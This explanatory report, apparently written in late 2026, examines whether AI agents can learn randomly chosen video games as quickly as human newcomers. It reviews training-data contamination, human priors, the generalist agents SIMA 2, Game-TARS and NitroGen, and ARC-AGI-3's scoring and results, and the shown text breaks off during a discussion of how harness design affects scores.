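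Uneven abilities hurt an AI more in a game than in a list of separate questions, because a game often requires several abilities at once. An AI that plans very well but cannot time a jump never gets past the first gap in a platform game, while a person who is mediocre at both slowly makes progress. Ying and colleagues found this pattern in AI GameStore. Most of the games in which models came close to the human median depend heavily on only one ability, and the models' scores fell sharply as games required more. Full commercial games usually combine more abilities than two-minute remakes do, so an AI with one severe weakness could do worse in them than its average ability would suggest.

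Unusual mistakes also matter if they persist. In the liquid-pouring puzzle, GPT-5.2 kept repeating forbidden moves, while people tried them at first but quickly worked out the rule. Models also sometimes described a half-full tube as empty. In a first game, such errors do no more harm than a beginner's ordinary mistakes. But the beginner has stopped making those mistakes by the tenth game, so an AI that was still making its errors would fail the condition on improvement, even if it had started at the beginner's level.

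## What the AI may know before it starts

People know a lot about a new game before they play it. They expect keys to open doors and long falls to hurt. An AI also starts with knowledge from its training. Alexander's rules forbid practice on the game itself and allow experience of other games. They don't mention training on guides, videos or source code for the game.

The ban on practice has to cover the time before the games are drawn. If a company trains an AI on the thousand most popular games on Steam and the testers draw one of them, the AI has practised that game, even though nobody prepared it for this test. Testers would therefore need a list of the games in its training data.

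Guides are harder to classify. An AI that has read the wiki of the unfamiliar strategy game knows to build farms before barracks, while a newcomer has to learn this through trial and error. But the AI still hasn't played the game, and many people also read a guide or watch a stream before they buy a game. Recordings that include the player's button presses are closer to practice, because a model that trains on them learns what to press in each situation. A reasonable rule would count such recordings as practice and allow written guides only if the human players may read them too.

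### Contamination and its remedies

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, images and code from the internet. Successful games have plenty of material online, including wikis, walkthroughs, videos and sometimes source code. Researchers call it contamination when a test game, or a guide to it, ends up in the training data. The model may then recognise the game from its title screen and recall the walkthrough, and testers may mistake memory for quick learning.

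Test results can also become unreliable even when the AI has memorised no walkthrough, because developers adjust their systems to public test games, as they did with Atari. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) lists this overfitting, biased selection and memorisation among the risks of testing planning programs only on established games.

How much the AI may already know depends on how the games are drawn. About half of Steam's 2025 releases had fewer than ten user reviews, and hardly anyone writes guides to games like that. A draw weighted by hours played would favour games like Dota 2, which players have been analysing for more than a decade.

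Written knowledge also does little to help a model that can't control the game. Google DeepMind's paper *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that two Gemini models without special training in game controls completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in ten 3D environments. Seven of these were commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim, which have extensive wikis. Contamination probably helps more in turn-based games, where the controls are easy.

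One remedy is to keep the test games private. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) used unpublished games, and ARC-AGI-3 has private games too. But secrecy hides only the particular game, since models have already learned common ideas such as path finding and matching. Private games can also leak, because anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet sends the game's screens to the company that runs it.

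Researchers can also make new games for the test. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* turned written rules into working games whose mechanics had not been used to design the programs being tested. AI GameStore's remakes are only partly new. Their code is new, but a model trained on text about *Angry Birds* has already learned what to do in a remake of it.

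For Alexander's question, the best remedy is to draw from games released after the model's training data ends, because these are real games that people made for players. Steam adds almost 70 games a day, or about 6,300 in three months. If 3% of those eventually reach 1,000 reviews, that leaves around 190 reasonably popular games. The AI must not search the web during the test, because guides to a popular new game appear within days.

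Researchers can also measure contamination instead of avoiding it. In their survey, Luo and colleagues mention SpireBench, a test based on the card game Slay the Spire, which has a version with renamed terms. If a model plays much worse with the new names, it was probably relying on what it had learned in training about the old ones.

### What people bring to a new game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much people depend on what they already know. They built a small platform game where the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink enemy. They then changed its appearance to hide familiar cues one at a time, keeping the layout and the shortest route the same.

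A different group of 120 people played each version. The researchers told them to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but did not tell them the goal.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
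| Empty space filled with textures that resemble platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden at once | about 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of 120 people reached the key first, because they could not see that it mattered. Players could still see where something interesting might be, and hiding the blocks among decoys raised the average time from 4.3 to 7.7 minutes. Knowing that a distinct object is worth investigating therefore seems to matter even more than knowing what the object is.

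Familiar physics and controls helped less. Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the average time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys.

The 20-minute figure is probably too low. Many people gave up on that version, the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25, and nobody could play for more than 30 minutes.

Dubey and colleagues tested whether the altered games were simply more confusing to look at by giving a smaller game to a reinforcement learning program that started with no knowledge of the world. Hiding the meanings of objects, the objects themselves or the difference between platforms and empty space made no significant difference to the program. It slowed down only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, and then it took nearly twice as many steps. The human players' difficulties therefore came mostly from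 losing cues they knew how to use.

The comparison would be unfair if the rules stripped the AI of all general knowledge but left the newcomer's intact. People might fail such a test too. Without the visual cues, they took about eleven times as long as ordinary newcomers (20 / 1.8), just outside Alexander's tenfold allowance. Finishing time in one small game is only a rough measure of learning speed, but it shows how much of a newcomer's quick progress comes from earlier experience.

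Earlier experience can also mislead. In another simple game, 30 people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, and never found the rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. An AI with fewer expectations could beat human newcomers at games like this, but a random selection will contain few such games because most designers want players to understand what they see.

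### Three agents with experience of many games

A generalist game agent learns from many games and then plays others using the screen and ordinary controls. Developers test whether its skills transfer by having it play held-out games, which were not in its training data. Three such agents appeared between October 2025 and January 2026: ByteDance's Game-TARS, Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, and NitroGen, from Nvidia and several American universities.

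| | SIMA 2 | Game-TARS | NitroGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Human play in seven commercial games and three research environments, followed by reinforcement learning | Over 20,000 hours of play from more than 500 games, plus text, images and other computer tasks | 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games |
| Input | Video frames and written instructions | Screen images, instructions and a record of recent play | A single image |
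| Output | Keyboard, mouse and text | Keyboard, mouse and text | Gamepad |
| Held-out games | ASKA, Minecraft, The Gunk and worlds generated by AI | Four browser games, the shooter VizDoom and the 3D simulator MiniWorld | One roguelike and one action role-playing game |
| Training on the held-out game before the test | None | None | Yes |
| Result against newcomers | "Approaching" their level | Beat the best newcomer in two of four browser games | Not compared |

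Each team had to find recordings that linked what players saw to what they pressed. DeepMind sometimes had one person give live instructions while another carried them out. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes how ByteDance asked players to think aloud so that the model could learn some of their reasoning as well as their key presses.

In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) found a cheaper source of data on which buttons players press. Some video creators show a picture of their gamepad in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. The researchers used a separate model to identify the pressed buttons from these pictures, with 96% accuracy per frame. They then covered the gamepad in the training videos so that NitroGen couldn't copy the buttons from the picture.

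### How the agents did on held-out games

SIMA 2's test comes closest to Alexander's comparison, because DeepMind recruited people who had played other video games but never ASKA or Minecraft. DeepMind chose ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, partly because it went on sale only in June 2024, so Gemini's training data was less likely to cover it. The Minecraft tasks came from a benchmark called MineDojo, and DeepMind used them to test whether the agent could apply information about the game from Gemini's training data.

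SIMA 2 beat its predecessor, SIMA 1, by "over 10%" in each game, which presumably means percentage points. In Minecraft, it completed 26 of 50 types of task, while SIMA 1 completed two. DeepMind suspects SIMA 1 did badly there partly because it lacked knowledge specific to Minecraft, so some of SIMA 2's advantage may come from guides and other writing about the game.

On their first attempts, the newcomers completed about 19% of a sample of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% of 25 tasks in ASKA. According to *SIMA 2*, the agent's initial performance is approaching theirs, although the DeepMind team warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. Longer time limits might have helped the people more, since they mostly failed by running out of time, while the agent failed by exploring badly.

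The newcomers also learned fast enough that, after two or three tasks, the researchers no longer considered them naive about the game's mechanics and layout. SIMA 2 has only a short memory of what it has seen and done, because a longer one would slow it down. So it could do nearly as well as a newcomer in the first few minutes and still fall behind soon afterwards.

The tasks were also much narrower than whole games. SIMA 2 tries to carry out instructions such as "Find a campfire". It got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-driven adventure game quite unlike its training games, but a person told it what to do along the way. Someone new to the game has to work that out alone. A larger Gemini model can give the instructions instead, though DeepMind showed this only in a few short demonstrations.

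SIMA 2 got much better at ASKA with practice. Gemini set it tasks and graded its attempts, and the agent trained on recordings of its own play. At first it succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training it succeeded at all of them, and its average grade was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for hours. Such training would be forbidden practice if it happened before the market's test, but during the test the playing time would count towards the tenfold allowance.

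Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), emphasises the agent's ability to apply an idea from one game in another, such as using what it knows about mining to harvest crops. The company acknowledges that long tasks, precise control and complex 3D scenes remain difficult. It gave access only to a small group of academics and game developers. According to NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Togelius called SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system to play several games had not succeeded.

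Game-TARS played whole games, though very small ones. In its best runs, it beat the best newcomer in a jumping game and a flying game. In VizDoom, based on the shooter Doom, it scored higher than GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on almost all of the four maps.

*Game-TARS* also has some of the best evidence that training on other games helps. The model's success rate in Minecraft rose from 42% to 65% after it trained on 200 billion more tokens (pieces of text or image) from other games, with the same keyboard and mouse controls. Adding pictures, text and other computer tasks raised it to 72%. But the training data included Minecraft too, so the other games were improving the model's play in a game it had already trained on.

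Experience with other games also gave Game-TARS bad habits. Even when told that the up arrow made the character jump, it might press the space bar, the jump key in most of its training games. It also tended to keep pressing W, the usual key for walking forward, whatever was on the screen. ByteDance reduced the problem by shuffling the keys during training and describing the new controls in the prompt. The model also sometimes stopped acting because it wrongly concluded that it had reached a goal. This was part of the reason its average score in Doom fell from 13.2 to 7.2 when it had to think before every action.

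NitroGen learned from more games than the other two, but its results are less useful for judging the market. Magne and colleagues tested it on 30 tasks in ten commercial games, such as beating a boss or reaching a certain place, without extra training on each game. It completed a fair number of them. It did about equally well in fixed levels, which it may have seen in videos, and in levels that the game generates anew each time, which suggests it did not depend much on memorised layouts. However, the ten games were not held out of its training data.

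To test transfer, the researchers removed one game from the training data, trained NitroGen on the rest and then on recordings of the missing game. They compared it with an identical model trained only on the missing game. Training on the other games first improved the success rate by an average of 10% in a roguelike, a kind of game whose levels change with each attempt, and 25% in a 3D action role-playing game. With 30 hours of recordings from the role-playing game, the gain was 52% for combat and 25% for navigation, but only 5% for tasks specific to that game.

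These are relative gains, so an improvement of 52% could mean a rise from 25% to 38%. More importantly, both models had trained on recordings of the game before the test, which amounts to practice.

NitroGen would also fail the market's condition on improvement. It processes one image at a time, keeps no record of earlier play, and its weights don't change during play, so it would play the tenth match no better than the first. Magne and colleagues describe it as a fast-reacting model that can't plan far ahead or follow instructions, and they hope later agents will build on it.

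### The successors of 2026

A study by Zhang and others, which Luo and colleagues summarise, helps to explain these results. It compared 120 combinations of model size, amount of data and variety of game worlds. Early in training, models learned to use the controls, which helped them in many worlds. Later they learned about particular worlds, which helped only in those worlds and similar ones. Training on more games may therefore produce an agent that can use the controls in almost any game, but it will still have to work out each game's rules.

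Several newer agents learn from games that developers generate or adapt for training. Player-1 first learned from 6,044 recordings and then practised in sixteen synthetic games. *Player-1* (2026) reports that simple aiming and shooting improved quickly, while 3D navigation and driving round a circuit took longer. According to Luo and colleagues, its smaller version completed 38.3% of a set of 300 Minecraft tasks, compared with 12.6% for the best rival. The newcomers DeepMind tested completed 19%, but their tasks were different, so this doesn't show that Player-1 beats beginners.

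Another project, Game2Player, turned web games into 568 training environments. After training on 307 hours of play from them, a fairly small model raised its progress score on *GameWorld* from 30.0% to 53.1%. Progress gives credit for unfinished tasks, so the share of tasks the model completed should be lower than 53.1%, and below the 55.3% of *GameWorld*'s human novice. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, beat that novice in the *VISTA* harness. On these browser games, a strong general model with good software around it seems to be ahead of a small model with special training.

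Not all of the new agents attempt unfamiliar games. Gamer succeeded 80.0% and 83.6% of the time on two side quests that its developers had held out, but both quests belong to Honkai: Star Rail, a game it had trained on for a long time. The agent in *ZETA* (2026) learned from recorded gamepad play of a single big-budget game. "Held-out" can mean a new level, a new quest or a whole new game, and only a whole new game is close to what Alexander asks.

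A study of browser games by Yi and others used new games. Their small model learned from two or three games and then tried two others. It completed the first task in 26 and 24 of 30 attempts, against at most 19 and 12 for other methods. No method completed the second task, which required more than the 100 steps allowed.

More varied experience may not help an agent until it has seen some of the new game. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026), researchers trained models to predict the next picture in up to 20 simple games and tested them on five others. At first, no model predicted more than 3% of the pictures exactly. Training on more games helped only after the models were trained further on 1,000 steps of human play in the new ones. The experiment was small, but it suggests that general experience can help an agent learn a new game faster without improving its first attempt.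 That would help with Alexander's condition on improvement if the agent could learn from its own play.

Developers have also started to train agents to discover the rules for themselves. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), a small model practised on 395 browser games, none of them in *GameWorld*, and was told only to work out the controls and make progress. This is much closer to a newcomer's situation than being given a list of tasks. But the researchers kept only games whose score changes often, which excludes many games where players wait a long time to find out whether they did well.

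### Do the held-out games resemble the training games?

SIMA 2's success in ASKA is less surprising because Valheim, one of its training games, is also about Vikings who gather wood, build shelters and fight. DeepMind acknowledges that the two held-out games on which it scored SIMA 2 have much in common with the training games, so it also tried SIMA 2 on The Gunk. On Manifold, an account run by three Claude agents argued that SIMA 2 would do worse on truly random genres. One trader expected a future version of SIMA to settle the market as YES. Another replied that SIMA 2's skills didn't include dodging creepers, which are exploding monsters in Minecraft, or fighting other players.

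Most commercial games resemble others, so a game's resemblance to those in the training data is not by itself a good objection. A random draw from Steam would include many survival games, platformers and shooters similar to games in any large training set, and human newcomers who have played similar games benefit too. A test that allowed only completely original games would be harder than the one Alexander described.

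The main weakness is that developers chose the held-out games instead of drawing them at random. If an agent matches newcomers in 70% of games from genres it knows and 20% of those from other genres, it passes only when more than 60% of the games drawn are from familiar genres. Nobody can estimate that share from a few games a developer picked.

The training data also has gaps in strategy and simulation games, two of Alexander's three examples. Action role-playing games, platformers and action-adventure games make up 62.5% of NitroGen's training hours, and Magne and colleagues expect it to have trouble with strategy and simulation games because they depend more on planning and the keyboard. Game-TARS did play a simple flying game in a browser, but none of the three agents had to learn a full flight simulator or a conventional strategy game that was new to it.

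## Games that hide their rules: ARC-AGI-3

When a new game resembles old ones, it is hard to tell whether an AI worked out the rules or recognised them. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests for AI, tried to remove that doubt with ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. A team of developers made its 135 small puzzle games for the test, and players get no instructions. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the benchmark. Its predecessors, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, used static puzzles instead of games.

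### What the player sees

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes games shown on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Players have at most seven actions: five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Many games use fewer. Nothing changes until the player acts. An AI model's prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Human players get the same prompt and, like the model, a list of the available actions. Both have to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning.

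In the public game cd82, for example, the screen shows a container, some paint and a pattern in the top-left corner. One key rotates the container and another dips it in the paint. The player has to realise that the aim is to copy the pattern, and that the container's position determines which side gets painted.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The developers let the games draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They banned letters, numbers, pictures of real objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". These bans remove many of the cues that helped people play the platform game Dubey and colleagues tested.

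The developers also tried to make the games different from each other and from existing video games. As a rough check, they asked whether one program could solve two of their games while being less than half as long as two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar. They also ran programs that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, to make sure nobody could get past the tutorial by luck.

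### The three sets of games

Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet, and keeps the last 55 for its annual competition. ARC Prize requires companies to delete all data from the semi-private tests, but acknowledges that some of it could leak over time.

It is unclear which games are harder. The technical report describes the private games as much harder than the public ones. In its testing policy, which dates from September or later, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and expects models to score lower on the public games.

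This section mostly uses the semi-private scores, because developers can study the public games as closely as they like. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reported near-perfect results on the public games in July, when the best semi-private scores were much lower.

### The human players

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, according to the *ARC-AGI-3* report. They tried 414 candidate games, about a third of which made it into the benchmark. Each person received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, though they could restart the current level. ARC Prize asked them to wrap up a game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

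About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation describes this as humans solving 100% of the games, which is true of people as a group but doesn't show how well a typical newcomer does. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145, or 42%, reached the end. Only ten of the games were finished by at least half of their players. In the two hardest, two of twelve players and two of fourteen finished.

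Some people may not have tried very hard. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, and someone who was stuck could earn more by moving on to an easier game. ARC Prize excluded people who rushed through many games with little effort, but it cannot have caught everyone who gave up early.

### How the scoring works

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions an AI needs with the number people needed. It counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without penalty.

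ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the calculation. For each level, the human baseline h is the median action count among the people who completed it. If the number of people is even, the slower of the two middle players sets the baseline. If the AI completes the level in a actions, its score for that level is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²).

If the human baseline is 40 actions and the AI takes 80, the AI scores (40 / 80)² = 25%. Squaring the ratio penalizes inefficiency more heavily, since the AI would score 50% without it. An AI that takes 40 actions scores 100%, and one that takes 37 or fewer scores the maximum of 115%. An AI that never completes the level scores zero.

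Later levels count for more. Level 2 has twice the weight of level 1, level 3 has three times the weight, and so on. For a game with n levels, the score is

(1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n),

but it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI completed. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21. An AI that completes only the tutorial therefore gets at most 1/21, or about 5%, and one that gets stuck after level 4 gets at most 10/21, or 48%. The final result is the average over all games.

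ARC Prize softened the scoring rules slightly in April. It originally used the second-best human as the baseline and capped each level at 100%, so a poor score on one level ruled out a perfect total even if the player beat the baseline on every other level. Now very efficient play on one level can make up for slightly inefficient play on another. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

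RHAE is much stricter than Alexander's condition on improvement. His condition would allow an AI to take ten times as many actions as a person, but that AI would score only 1% under the RHAE formula. In practice it would score zero, because ARC Prize stops a model on any level once it has used five times the human number of actions. A score near zero therefore doesn't prove that an AI would fail the market's test.

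The human standard is also higher than it looks, because the baseline for later levels comes only from people who got that far, and they are probably the better players. In the public game sp80, two of twelve people finished all six levels. The median player finished two and could score at most 3/21, or 14%.

Five of the public games had exactly ten players each, and ARC Prize published how far each player got. Even with full credit for every level they completed, these players would have averaged only about 67%. An AI that scores 100% has therefore done considerably better than a typical newcomer.

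### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, commercial models could barely get past a tutorial. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%.

The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of the two models playing public games to find out what went wrong.

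Most often, a model noticed what an action did but never used it to understand the whole game. In cd82, Opus 4.7 discovered after four steps that a key rotated the container, and it saw the paint two steps later, but it never connected the two. Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training, such as Tetris or Frogger. GPT-5.5 treated one game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a wall of bricks. Game-TARS similarly pressed the space bar to jump because that had worked in other games.

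Models could also win a level despite misunderstanding its rules. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, and the model never recovered from its mistake. These models failed more because they misunderstood the games than because they were slow, so extra time alone would probably not have helped them much.

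Scores rose quickly in the second half of the year. The table shows ARC Prize's results on the semi-private games under two set-ups. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features, including one that preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
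|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The dated scores from July onwards come mainly from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not specify the set-up. Claude Opus 5 almost certainly ran in the Standard set-up, because ARC Prize introduced Provider Adapter results only in September, with GPT-6 Astra. The Standard scores for October and November come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Fable 5.2's 97.7% must be a Provider Adapter score, since its Standard score is 81.2%.

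Comparing scores across the two columns exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different set-ups. Within the Standard harness, the best score still rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in under eight months.

Smaller and cheaper models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% in November. Inkling 2 Small solves 82% of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, so doing well on those does not guarantee that a model can explore a game and work out its aim.

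### How efficiently GPT-6 Astra learned

The percentages understate how well the best models now play, because the score stops rising soon after an AI passes the human baseline. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that, with the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

These counts include the actions players take to find out how a game works, so Astra discovered the rules and goals with less experience than the newcomers who completed the same levels. It kept notes in a shorthand it had made up, recording where objects were, what they did and which steps it planned next.

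The strongest models tended either to fail to understand a game or, once they understood it, to play about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AIs to need many more actions than people even in the games they solved. These models would not need Alexander's tenfold allowance on games like these.

Even the lower column of scores may meet the market's standard. Fable 5.2's 81.2% in the Standard harness is above the 67% ceiling for people in those five public games, and Astra's 62.7% is close to it. This comparison is only suggestive, because the AI and human figures come from different games and the semi-private ones may be easier. But if Alexander drew his random games from ARC-AGI-3 and allowed the AI to pause, the current leading models would very probably pass.

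Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. The market sets no limit on cost.

### The offline competition

ARC Prize also runs a public contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. ARC Prize allows no internet access during the tests, so competitors cannot use commercial models like GPT-6 or Claude. This also keeps the private games off AI companies' servers, which makes leaks much less likely. Competitors have to publish their methods and run everything on limited hardware.

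In a small preview contest in 2025, the company Tufa Labs won with 12.58% on three hidden games. Its program learned to predict which actions would change the screen, then tried as many of these as possible, hoping to find a winning sequence. By 30 June 2026, the three leading entries all used open language or vision-language models with around 30 billion parameters. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs was first again, with a model that wrote and ran short Python programs as it played. The team found that the model played worse when given hand-made tools.

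ARC Prize announced the final results on 4 December. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, as Faisal reports, and Yi-Chia Chen's entry, Fields Model, came second. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize, which required a score of 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. A separate, private leaderboard decides the prizes. The system used an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on a single graphics card, and had nine hours to play. The agent tested its ideas about a game with short bursts of actions. It saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful code in files it could consult later. Its developers did not train any weights on the test games. Frieder credits the result to many small improvements and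 found no single one that mattered most.

The competition is weaker evidence for Alexander's question than the tests of commercial models are, because competitors had more than seven months to build systems for one type of game. The programmers in his question get days to connect a general-purpose AI to randomly selected games.

### Did the leading models prepare for the test?

AI companies may also have prepared their models for ARC-AGI-3, on purpose or by accident. ARC Prize believes this happened with the two earlier benchmarks. In a test on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmark's number code for colours in its reasoning, such as 3 for green, although the prompt didn't mention the code. Its training data probably included many ARC puzzles.

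A company could do the same for ARC-AGI-3 by generating thousands of similar games and training a model on them. ARC Prize tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but outsiders cannot see everything that went into a commercial model.

Such training would not break the market's rules, since Alexander allows experience with other games. But it would make the scores a poorer guide to how the same model would handle a flight simulator, because a model that has practised on thousands of coloured grids has learned what kinds of rules their designers like.

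Preparation probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The games' mechanics differ a good deal, and the same model scores more than 30 points higher when it can keep its earlier reasoning. If it were mostly recalling solutions from training, keeping that reasoning should matter less.

### From coloured grids to commercial games

Planning and discovering hidden rules were among the models' weakest areas in AI GameStore's tests in February. ARC-AGI-3 requires both, so its results are good evidence that the best models have since overcome these weaknesses, at least in small games.

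ARC-AGI-3 does not test precise timing, another weakness in February, because its designers deliberately left out reflexes and the games are turn-based. None of them resembles a shooter or a flight simulator.

The games are also short, and the median successful human attempt took 8.1 minutes. An agent that remembers everything that happened in that time may still lose track of its plans in a long campaign. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed goals and are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Many commercial games involve luck, human opponents or goals that players choose.

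The effect of familiar objects and genres is hard to predict. People would play better, as the experiment by Dubey and colleagues showed, so the human standard would rise. Models have also read about doors, keys and farms and might gain even more, but the mistaken guesses about Tetris and Breakout show that this knowledge can mislead them.

One studio made all 135 games with the same software and design rules, and dropped those that too few people could finish, a filter that games on Steam don't go through. Even a perfect score on 55 of the studio's games is therefore mostly evidence of how well an AI would play that studio's next game.

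Finally, ARC-AGI-3 makes seeing and acting very easy for a model. The model receives the grid as 4,096 numbers, each standing for a colour, and responds with one of at most seven actions. In a commercial game, it would have to find a small health bar in a detailed 3D scene, or the right button in a crowded menu, and then click in the right place.

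## Connecting a model to a game

Alexander gives programmers a few days to connect the AI to a game. The quality of their harness greatly affects the AI's score. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 on a set of games with one harness and 99 on the same games with another.

### From the screen to the key press

In the example of the unfamiliar strategy game, the harness first captures the state of play, usually as a screenshot. AI GameStore's standard harness takes five screenshots per second of game time so the model can detect which way things are moving.

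The harness also determines what information the model receives. A model's context window limits how much text and how many images it can take in at once, and a long game soon exceeds that limit. *GameWorld*'s standard agent keeps only the screenshots, reasoning and actions from the previous two steps. In the strategy game, such an agent could see that it had run out of food but would have no record of building six barracks ten minutes earlier.

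Notes are one remedy. Another is compaction, in which the model or its software summarises the session so far and play continues from the summary.

The harness has to turn the model's reply into a key press or click. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* accepts either ordinary text containing the name of an available action or a structured reply with exactly one action. For a click, the structured reply must include two whole numbers from 0 to 63. If the format is wrong, the harness prompts the model again.

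Those two numbers can specify 4,096 positions, while a 1,920 × 1,080 screen has about two million. After each action, the harness captures the new screen and the cycle repeats until the game ends or the agent reaches a limit on time or actions.

### When the harness starts to play

A harness can give the model only what a human player gets, or it can handle part of the play itself. The table is ordered from least help to most.

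| Connection | What the harness adds to ordinary play | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Screen, keyboard and mouse | Nothing | *GameWorld*'s computer-use agents |
| Screen with viewing tools | Enlarged details, earlier frames, exact colours | *VISTA* |
| Screen as numbers | An exact reading of every cell | ARC-AGI-3's official harness |
| Object feed | The identity and position of each object | A list of enemy coordinates |
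| Purpose-built interface | Data collected from across the game | Claude in RollerCoaster Tycoon |
| Automated skill | Part of the play itself | An aimbot |

Traders on Manifold have argued about several of these. One reported that Claude could manage much of the theme-park game RollerCoaster Tycoon pretty well but struggled with spatial reasoning. Another, who had bought NO shares, objected that Claude needed a custom interface to gather the data for it.

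A third trader thought Claude Code already played the online role-playing game RuneScape as competently as an amateur, after a developer had spent what looked like a few days connecting it. Someone replied that Claude was only doing small tasks for its user, and that finishing a whole questline would be more convincing. This objection is about who is playing rather than about the interface, because when a person chooses every goal, that person is doing some of the playing.

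The harness does part of the playing when it makes decisions that a newcomer would have to learn to make. Which decisions those are depends on the game. In a turn-based strategy game, a list of visible units makes the screen easier to read, but the model still has to decide what to do with them. In a shooter, spotting enemies and aiming are most of what a beginner finds hard, so the same kind of list removes much of the challenge, and an aimbot removes nearly all of it. A list that includes enemies behind walls gives the AI information no human player has.

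Testers could check this by replacing the model with a program that chooses actions at random. If an aimbot that walks at random still beats most newcomers, the harness is responsible for the result.

A harness can also contain its builders' knowledge of a particular game. The Decoder, a news site about AI, describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-crafted harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game.

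### One model in seven set-ups

*VISTA*, published by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2026, has the best evidence on how much a fairly general harness can affect a model's performance. The researchers kept the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same and changed the software around it one step at a time. The scores are for the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, and a score of 100 means the model used about as few actions as the human baseline.

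| Change, added to everything above it | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with each frame as a grid of numbers | 13.33 |
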